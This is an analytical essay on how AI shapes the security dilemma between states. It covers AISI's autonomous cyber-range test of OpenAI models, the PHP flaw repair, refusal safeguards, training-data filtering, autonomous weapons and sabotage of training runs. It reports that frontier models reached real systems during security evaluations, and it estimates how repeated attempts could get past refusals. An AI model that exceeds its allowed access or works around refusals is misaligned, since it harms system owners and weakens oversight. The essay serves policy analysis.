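Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argued in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) that most hacking between states is espionage and that governments treat it as such. They expect to be spied on, and when they find an intruder they usually expel him, complain and carry on rather than escalate towards war. Glaser's point about greed supports this. If nearly every capable state breaks into its rivals' networks, finding one more intrusion should hardly change a government's estimate of the intruder's motives.

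Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan made a related argument in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), that cyber attacks take a long time to prepare, often have uncertain effects, and rarely do enough damage to force a government to escalate. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton questioned the assumption that attacking is easy. She estimated that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

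So far the evidence on escalation supports these critics. The United States and China have each accused the other of entering vital networks, and neither has gone to war over it. Buchanan could answer that none of these discoveries came during a crisis like that of July 1914, in which a government would have only days to judge an intruder's purpose. That is fair, but it also means his most worrying case is still untested.

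Several of the objections rest on cost and delay. They were written before a machine could do most of the work.

### The AI Security Institute's test

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which people or models can practise attacks. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none and its security controls were stronger. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

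| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had only in April become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

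The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not show how the models behave with safeguards on, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within fifteen hours. The effect of the setup error is harder to weigh, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same head start, the error cannot explain the whole difference between the models.

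Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models for security risks, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and found a large but less complete advance. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate was 39% on "Hard" tasks, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63% on easy tasks, compared with 14%. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". A government's best-defended systems may be more like the Elite tasks than like Zero Energy.

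Slayton's estimate for Stuxnet would need redoing at these prices. The effect on Buchanan's argument is less obvious. He thought states had to break in early because breaking in was slow. If breaking in takes a day, a government can leave its rival's power grid alone in peacetime and still expect to get in when a war starts, which removes one reason for the intrusions that cause alarm. But the rival then loses the warning that a long preparation gives. Governments that doubt they could get past alert defenders quickly enough will presumably keep breaking in early.

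The test itself would be ambiguous to a foreign observer. AISI published its report partly so that companies would improve their defences, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises them, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had also reviewed the design of the range. An official in Beijing could read the report and learn that a British government body had been able to use one of the world's most capable hacking models before its release, with the safeguards off. The report contains no sign that GCHQ used the model for spying, but it would be difficult to prove this to Beijing.

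### The PHP repair

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed on Zero Energy, had already helped to find one of the year's most serious flaws, in PHP, a programming language that perhaps 70% of websites use. PHP's maintainers took part in an OpenAI repair programme that gave open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that most people could not use. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, researchers at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the critical flaw in August 2026. Another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one.

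Two flaws in PHP could let an outsider run programs on a website's server. Researchers using AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working attacks, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. They developed the attacks as part of an audit meant to get the flaws repaired.

For two months, a coalition led by OpenAI helped the PHP maintainers prepare fixes while keeping the flaws secret. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies wanted the patches ready when the flaws were disclosed because AI models can now quickly produce attacks on a newly revealed flaw. They nearly succeeded, but word leaked early, and on 21 October companies around the world hurried to install the patches while many sites went offline as a precaution. TechTarget's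 *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that temporarily limited access.

A website owner that morning faced a small version of the choice in the earlier examples. The chance of an attack was uncertain, but waiting could lead to a stolen database, while taking the site offline needlessly would mean only a few hours without visitors. Going offline therefore made sense even if an attack was unlikely. Owners could protect their sites without harming anyone else, whereas Germany's way of acting early in 1914 was to invade Belgium.

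Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaw before attackers did. That is probably right about large-scale attacks, but two teams had found the flaw independently, so a third could have found it without disclosing it. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

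In the PHP case, private researchers and companies found the flaws, maintainers fixed them, and the attackers people feared were mostly criminals, not states. The case still shows the problem a foreign government would face. If Chinese intelligence had learned of the project in September, it would have found a secret effort, led by an American company, with working attacks against software used by a large share of the world's websites, including Chinese ones. OpenAI could truthfully have said that it was only preparing a repair, but a company helping the NSA could have said the same.

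Telling every government in advance would have dealt with that suspicion, but it would also have alerted every government's hackers. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from the experience. Under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This is somewhat reassuring, since the maintainers of an international project have less reason than a company or an intelligence agency to favour one country. But the plan does not cover flaws that the finder never reports.

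Governments have their own rules for what happens after someone finds a software flaw. American officials decide case by case whether to tell the software maker or keep the flaw for intelligence and other government purposes, under a process whose charter the White House published in 2017. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how such reports can reach the Ministry of State Security. Fast reporting helps repair but also gives spies an early look at unpatched flaws. Each government can read the other's rules but cannot see how many flaws the other keeps.

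### Whether AI favours attack

Repairs on this scale are now common. In early November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quoted Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but warned of many more attacks because old weaknesses "can now be discovered and exploited" on a new scale. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

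Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that an attacker's problems are technical while a defender's are political. An attacker who runs an AI agent on somebody else's network loses little if the agent breaks something. A hospital that lets an agent rewrite its systems could lose its patient records, so somebody has to approve the change, which takes time.

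Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software designed for red teaming, in which friendly hackers attack an organization at its request to find its weak points. They combined this software with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses involved was new. So AI has helped attackers mainly by making attacks faster and cheaper, and organizations would have been much safer if they had already made the widely recommended repairs.

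A large campaign to repair software flaws can itself push a rival government to attack sooner. A government that secretly knows of a flaw in another state's systems can no longer use it once that state installs a patch. If it expects to need the flaw soon, the repair campaign gives it a reason to use it now. Belgium's trench-digging around Liège put the same pressure on Moltke, who had to attack before the Belgians finished.

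A security test can turn into an intrusion. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. The companies were trying to measure danger, but the owner of a system that a model entered would still have found an intruder. A foreign ministry that found one during a crisis would have had a hard time believing it was only a test, even though it was.

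### Separating repair from attack

Developers have tried to allow defensive uses of their models and block offensive ones. OpenAI does this by deciding which requests to refuse. It reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets a stricter limit for accounts it considers high-risk.

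This is a large improvement, but users can try more than once. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one through. In practice they would not be independent, and OpenAI's monitoring might catch the user first. A foreign government could test the public service and find roughly the same refusal rate, but it would learn nothing about what OpenAI, or a government OpenAI trusts, can do with the safeguards off. AISI's test has already shown that such access exists.

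Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to weaken the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

Without the attack material, Kimi therefore kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the earlier model. Most of the skill presumably came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at everything else, including repair. The filter still had some value. If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering roughly doubled the model's failure rate.

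Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so American officials can run the model and check the 81%. They can't tell from the weights alone exactly what Moonshot left out of the training data, whether it kept a stronger version, or whether it gave one to the Chinese state. The 90.5% figure suggests that Moonshot had some version trained on the attack material for comparison. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in.

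The filter is a weak signal by Montgomery's standard, because a state that planned attacks would gladly let its companies release a weaker model to the world while it used a stronger one at home. It would lose about as little as France did by keeping its troops ten kilometres from the border. But Moonshot's stated aim was to limit misuse, and the filter can be useful against criminals even if it doesn't reassure the US government.

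Formal verification is closer to a purely defensive tool, like a fort. It means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, in a form that a computer can check. This used to be extremely slow. The proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

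A foreign government can check this without trusting Anthropic, by running the proof checker itself and reading exactly which property the proof establishes. That property may be narrow, since a program with no memory errors can still give its data to the wrong person, and the proof for the RISC-V library covers inputs only up to a certain size. But a proof that a library does not crash cannot be used to break into a computer.

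The work that leads to the proof is less purely defensive than the proof itself. Claude had to find and patch bugs in some of the libraries before it could prove them safe, and anyone who knew of those bugs could use them to attack users who had not yet installed the patches. Jervis's remark about aggressors and forts also applies, because a state that had secretly verified its own military software would have less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to strike.

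Publishing the proofs protects everyone who uses an open-source library, including the rival. A government that was relying on a secret flaw in that library would lose it. An attacker would therefore be more reluctant to publish than a defender, so publishing would be evidence of defensive intent. The signal would be stronger from a government than from Anthropic, whose choices reveal little about which flaws American intelligence agencies are keeping secret. But an attacker could still send the signal by publishing proofs only for libraries it didn't need to exploit.

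| Attempt to separate the uses | What a foreign government could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's refusals and account limits | How often the public service refuses | Who can use the model without safeguards |
| Moonshot's filtered training data | How well the released model hacks | Whether a stronger version exists, and who has it |
| Published patches, as for PHP | That a particular flaw has a fix | How many flaws the finder kept |
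| Machine-checked proofs | That the published code has the stated property | Which code the rival's computers actually run |

If governments want to rely on each other's defences, they need to know which software the other country is actually running. To confirm that a Chinese power company runs the verified version of a software library, American officials would need China to let inspectors in, or would have to break into the company's network.

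## Autonomous weapons and AI in military command

Weapons are easier to monitor than a search for software flaws, because a satellite can photograph a drone on a runway. But the photograph does not show the software that determines where the drone may fly, what it treats as a target and whether it needs permission to fire. An observer can therefore count a rival's drones correctly without knowing what they are for.

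### Changing a force's role without moving it

In 1914, an army guarding a frontier usually had to bring up more troops by train before it could invade in strength, and anyone watching the railways could have seen them coming.

Suppose a navy keeps forty armed drones at a coastal base to watch for approaching warships. One night it sends them a software update that lets them recognize a rival's supply ships, patrol as far as the rival's harbour, and fire even if they lose contact with their operators. A satellite photograph taken the next morning would show the same forty drones in the same places, although they could now start a blockade.

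A software update cannot give a drone more fuel or add a missile, so the airframe still limits what the force can do. A long campaign also needs munitions, spare parts and crews, which travel by road and ship. A careful navy would test the update first, perhaps on flights that a rival could watch. But if the munitions are already at the base, a short surprise attack might need no visible preparation.

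In July 1914 Germany's loss from waiting, *L* in the earlier examples, rose each day as Russia prepared. If a rival can change its drones' role overnight, *L* is always high, so a government at least won't get sudden news that pushes it to act today instead of next week. But in a crisis the government will want evidence that its rival is not about to attack, and a quiet drone base is much weaker evidence of that than a quiet railway would have been in 1914.

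### Drones, missile defence and planning

In August 2026 Chinese state television showed three of the air force's drones working together. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) reports that the armed GJ-3A takes over tracking and surveillance from two other aircraft. The drones supply intelligence to the army, the navy and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Tracking an American carrier could help China defend its coast or aim the first shot of a war. American analysts can learn the drone's size and probable payload from the footage, but not which of these uses China intends.

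Training can be even harder to observe when the drones are simulated, because satellite images would show no extra aircraft. International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026) reports that Chinese fighter pilots now practise with simulated drone wingmen, and that US analysts see a growing risk to American and Taiwanese defences.

Drones may still make the security dilemma milder if they favour the defender. In *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*, Harper (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, warned in September that American formations must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems". Troops who move in the open are easier to hunt than troops who have dug in. Around Taiwan, however, both sides would have to move, China across a strait to invade and the United States across an ocean to help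 defend the island. Chinese drones that kept American ships away would protect China's coast but also shield an invasion.

Strategists have long worried that missile defence, though it looks purely protective, works best for a state that strikes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 300 single-warhead missiles that can reach the United States, and that American defences can stop 50. If China struck first with all of them, the defences would stop a sixth, and 250 would get through. If the United States struck first and destroyed 240, China could fire only 60 in return. The defences would stop five-sixths of those, and ten would get through.

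AI could improve those defences without adding any interceptors. Suppose the United States has 200 interceptors and must fire four at each incoming missile, partly because its software cannot reliably tell warheads from decoys. If better software made two enough, the same 200 could stop 100 missiles, which is more than China would have left after an American first strike. Chinese satellite images would still show 200 interceptors, so they would not reveal the improvement.

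The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 relied on such counting. It limited American and Soviet interceptors and restricted large radars, which took years to build and were hard to hide. The United States left the treaty in 2002. A similar new treaty would miss some of the most important improvements, although a state that wanted to stop hundreds of missiles would still need many interceptors.

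China already treats American missile defence as a threat. In May 2025, when President Trump presented his plan for Golden Dome, a national shield that would include interceptors in orbit, China's foreign ministry called it strongly offensive. China Military's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after the United States confirmed that it had weapons in space, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged Washington to uphold strategic stability, though he was talking about weapons in orbit generally.

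AI for surveillance, targeting and planning is the hardest of these preparations to see. It can help a military staff detect an attack in time to respond, or plan one faster. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) counts more than 359 Chinese surveillance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. The Pentagon can count satellites because they are in orbit, but it has no similar way to count the programs that analyze their images.

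The Chinese and American militaries are both adopting such programs. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) says that in 2024 China invested in AI for drones, intelligence analysis and decision support. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform that gives its workforce commercial AI models. An observer can infer almost nothing about a rival's plans from the fact that its headquarters uses a chatbot.

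### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and personnel that usually belong to the army, navy and air force. Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said that no single type of drone had won the war in Ukraine, and that the lesson was to build a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

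Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a one-page memo of 30 November, the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The team setting it up had to send the armed forces guidance on carrying out the plan and on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and name a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law.

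The memo gives the command the mission of building large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange". A state wins that exchange when its weapons cost less than what the enemy spends countering them or loses to them. Jervis defined the offence-defence balance by a similar comparison, but the memo does not specify whether the command should strengthen defence or offence. Cheap drones could do either, by sinking an invasion fleet or by wearing down a country's air defences before an attack.

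The budget is just as ambiguous. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Pentagon wants to triple spending on autonomous warfare and has requested $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology. Counter-drone weapons are closer to purely defensive, but they can also protect an advancing army.

China can therefore learn far more about this command than Germany learned about Russia's preparatory period. The press has reported its purpose, its deadlines and the size of its budget request. But Hegseth wants drone units to learn and adapt constantly, and if they succeed, their software will change constantly too. A Chinese analyst who somehow learned of one more update would have little reason to think it significant.

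The announcements may also exaggerate how fast the United States will move. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI. The Chinese news portal China.com reported in October that experts saw many obstacles before the command could function. A planner who treated Hegseth's timetable as already achieved would repeat Joffre's mistake with the German planning document.

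### How each side describes the other

The closest Chinese programme is part of the national Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan's outline, which China published in March 2026, has a subsection on building advanced combat forces that covers unmanned and intelligent warfare. Tang notes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that the plan also calls for "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA) faster. He thinks the PLA could become much stronger if China carries out the plan, but he takes its repetition of old policies as a sign that those policies had limited effect.

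In June the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, described building unmanned intelligent forces as a complete restructuring of technology, theory, organization and thinking. Jamestown's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* adds that Chinese writers have warned against judging modernization by technology alone.

The table separates official statements about these preparations from the views of analysts.

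| Speaker | Subject | Reading | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth | The US command | A response to changes in drone warfare and targeting | Official statement about his own side |
| Xie Hao, a Chinese researcher | The US command, before Hegseth announced it | It would help the US seize an advantage and might worsen an arms race | Analyst, in the military's newspaper |
| US Department of Defense | Chinese command systems | AI would help China "identify and exploit weak points in the U.S. operational system" | Official assessment, drawing on Chinese military writings |
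| US analysts | Chinese pilots' drone training | A growing risk to US and Taiwanese defences | Analysts |
| Chinese foreign ministry | US weapons in space | A military build-up that the US should stop expanding | Official statement |

Xie's comment appeared in *PLA Daily* on 2 July, after a US Senate committee had approved a similar command. He expected the command to connect intelligence, strikes and logistics, and warned of uncontrollable risks. None of the readings in the table treats the other side's programme as preparation for an imminent attack. An analyst could infer "strike first" from "seize an advantage", but that would be conjecture. The two governments may say more alarming things in secret.

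The American assessment reports that Chinese military writings show "significant anxiety" about American competition, and that Beijing attributes American policy to the United States' need for an external enemy. It then criticizes China for failing to reflect on its own actions, but the passage does not address whether American actions might reasonably cause some of that anxiety. Jervis would recognize this blind spot, which the British officer who wrote about the Seistan railway in 1903 also had.

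### Experiments on drones and escalation

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame to study how people would react to autonomous weapons in a crisis. It involved the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas in a future where such weapons were common. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation that the players had not intended.

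Increasing a weapon's autonomy is a poor signal unless the other side can see how autonomous the weapon is. It can also be dangerous, because a machine that may fire without human approval is less able to detect that the enemy is trying to back down. But a single wargame cannot show how often this would happen, and in 2020 the players had to imagine most of the technology.

*Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, used a better design for measuring cause and effect. Groups of national security professionals played the same crisis, but the enemy shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Groups that lost a drone escalated less. This suggests that unmanned forces could calm a crisis, because a government that loses only a machine has no one to avenge.

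The effect might weaken if a state depended on its drones to detect an attack, because losing a surveillance drone would then raise *L* even if nobody died. Governments could also take more risks with drones because losing one matters less, so a lower chance of escalation in each incident would not guarantee fewer wars.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts playing in teams, and to language models simulating such teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in the actions they chose. The models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones would advise. It still suggests a problem for intelligence officers, who may know how a rival's generals think but not what its software would recommend.

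None of these experiments tested how officials interpret a software change. A researcher could show two groups the same photographs of a drone base and tell only one group that the drones had just received an update. If that group recommended more countermeasures, the difference would measure how much alarm an ambiguous update causes.

### Advance notice, and what to announce about code

During the Cold War, European governments partly solved the problem of ambiguous preparations by ordinary armies. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce large military activities in advance. This is a confidence-building measure, an agreed step that lets rivals see what a preparation is for.

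A state had to give at least forty-two days' notice of an exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It had to describe the exercise's purpose, place and dates, and invite observers if at least 17,000 troops took part. A state that still had doubts could demand an inspection. The other government had to answer within twenty-four hours of the request and admit the inspectors within thirty-six, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. In August 1987 American officers used this right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

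Had such rules existed in 1914, Russia could not easily have passed off frontier deployments as manoeuvres. A large exercise that Russia had not announced six weeks earlier would have been a warning. But the document let a state test its troops with a surprise alert and notify others only when they began to move. An attacker could exploit this exception.

Later agreements kept the basic system, which can be informative even when it fails. In February 2022, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the troops massing near its border, then requested a meeting, which Russia did not attend. Russia had refused an easy opportunity to reassure its neighbour, days before invading.

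Governments can argue over a notice even when it is genuine. In July 2026 the US State Department complained that China had announced a missile test too late and with too little detail. China Military's *US' criticism on China's missile test typical example of double standards* (2026) reports China's reply that the test was routine, aimed at no country, and announced promptly. A missile launch is a single event that any major power can detect. Governments would find it much harder to agree on adequate notice of a change in code.

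They could begin with the following.

| What a state could announce | What a rival could check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| That it has updated a weapon's software | Whether the software changed, if inspectors can reach the weapon | A repair and an attack plan can look the same |
| Large exercises with autonomous weapons | How many drones fly, where, and roughly how they behave | The state practises an attack in simulation |
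| Areas its drones will not enter | Radar tracks | The state changes the rule on the day it attacks |
| That it stores missiles away from its drones | Satellite photographs and inspections | The state hides more missiles nearby |

A state could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, which would show whether the software had changed without revealing it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could later compute the fingerprint again from the software on a drone and compare the two. They would still need to trust the equipment that reads the software, and units that update their software every week would produce a new fingerprint every week.

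Storing the missiles away from the drones seems more promising. If arming the drones takes two days and a convoy of lorries, changing their role takes two days, regardless of the software. A state that did this would be deliberately recreating the delay that trains imposed in 1914. It would also be slower to respond to a surprise attack, as one would expect from Montgomery's account of reassurance, and a government that feared such an attack might well refuse.

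### Proposals and agreements

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, suggested that states discuss how they test military AI, mark autonomous systems so that others can identify them, and keep such systems out of some areas. They also proposed strict human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. This agreement would be modeled on a 1972 American-Soviet one that set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other.

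Like the French ten-kilometre order, an exclusion zone would make an accidental clash less likely, but a state planning an attack could accept one without giving up much. Marking helps a ship's captain decide how to treat an approaching drone, but the drone's instructions can change while its markings stay the same. Both measures do more to reduce the risk of accidents than to reveal intentions. They are still worth having, because an accident during a crisis could be mistaken for an attack.

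Governments have taken up parts of the list. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. China and Russia had not, so the declaration had the least effect between the rivals most suspicious of each other. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

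Progress between Washington and Beijing resumed in the autumn of 2026. On 26 September, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments would create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. If the channel covers military systems, it could be useful after a drone accident. But it will help only if officials do not use it to mislead each other, as Yanushkevich used his word of honour.

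On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Requiring only that humans be involved would still allow an officer to approve a hundred targets in ten minutes.

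People do not always check a machine's advice well, either. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were less prone to this. The participants were not military officers, but the result suggests that training matters as much as the formal right to overrule the machine.

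Having a well-trained human involved in every decision would not show a rival whether a force was meant for defence or attack, because humans plan attacks too, as officers did for the assault on Liège. The agreement may make machines less likely to start a war by mistake, but it does not constrain a government that intends to start one.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014 but have not produced binding rules, which both the United States and Russia have resisted.

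Rules about which targets a machine may select, or how closely a person must supervise it, could protect civilians and prevent some accidents. They would do more to ease the security dilemma if they also covered things inspectors can see, such as where a state keeps its munitions.

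## Training runs and data centres read as a bid for dominance

A rival knows that the drones at a drone base are military because the base belongs to an armed force. A data centre usually belongs to a company, which may use the same building to answer customers' questions, host experiments and carry out training runs, the computations that produce AI models and often last months. An outside observer can see the building and its power lines but not which of these tasks the chips are being used for.

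Even an observer who knew that a training run was under way would not know what the model was for. The company might sell it to accountants, use it to repair software, license it to an army for planning attacks, or use it to design a better model. Developers and their customers decide much of this after the run has started. In July 1914, Russian and French generals hid their plans for their frontier troops in a war, but they knew what those plans were. A company that starts a run in January may not know what its government will want from the model in September, so a rival has little reason to rely on the company's assurances, even if they are sincere.

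AI companies also describe their own growth in strategic terms. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power among nations. Anthropic meant this as a case for defending democracies. But a Chinese official who believed the claim about the balance of power would have good reason to fear Anthropic's next data centre, even if it mostly served civilian customers.

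### Military or civilian, offence or defence

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some technologies with both military and civilian uses but not others. They adapt Jervis's idea of distinguishability, which was about whether an observer can tell if a rival's forces are for attack or defence. Vaynman and Volpe apply it to whether an observer can tell if a technology is in military or civilian use.

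Whether something is military and whether it is a threat are separate questions. A German officer who saw Russian cavalry at Mława knew it was military but could not tell whether it meant to attack. A military AI model that only looks for flaws in its own army's software is defensive, while a civilian model can help someone break into a power grid. A government that was certain a data centre was civilian would therefore still not know whether it was a threat.

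Vaynman and Volpe add a second variable, integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Integration matters because inspectors learn about more than compliance. Someone who inspects a drone factory to check a limit on armed drones may also learn how to copy its engines or where to bomb it. States need to let rivals see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspections make them vulnerable.

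| | Military use is easy to tell from civilian | Military use is hard to tell from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects for an agreement: long-range missiles | States need close inspections but can usually accept them: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Inspections would reveal too much, but states need fewer of them: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, space technology |

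They examined twenty-four technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. They judged how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses by a technology's physical properties, how far military and civilian development overlap, how states deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. The uses of a large AI model are hard to tell apart on all four measures. Military and commercial models can use the same chips, go through the same early training and run in the same data centres, and converting one into the other may take a few weeks of further training or just new instructions.

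In a later paper in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. To move it out, they propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would use watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols to make military AI look different from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets.

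Through the cartel, a rival could learn which systems an army was using that day. This would help in a crisis, much as markings on a drone do. It would do less to ease fears of a bid for dominance, because the training run that most worried a rival might be a civilian one, by a company with no military contract, and the state could take over the finished model.

### The threat of mutual sabotage

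In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose managing the danger by threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

They argue that a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could threaten the survival of every other state. If it lost control, the AI itself could do so. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project whichever outcome they thought more likely.

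They then argue that stopping it would be fairly easy. A rival could secretly interfere with a training run through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Because a state should expect an aggressive bid for dominance to be sabotaged, it should not make one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate.

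Mutual sabotage differs most from nuclear deterrence in when a state must act. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice, whereas a state relying on sabotage has to act before the harm occurs, on its own judgement of what a rival's project will become. This is closer to the preventive reasoning of German leaders in 1914 than to Cold War deterrence.

Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the rest of the argument depends on the premise that the first country to reach superintelligence could use its lead to build still better AI and dominate the others. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a country could dominate nuclear-armed rivals this way. He argues that even a very advanced AI could not guarantee a disarming first strike or a perfect defence, because nobody could test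 either under real conditions and the other side could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems offline.

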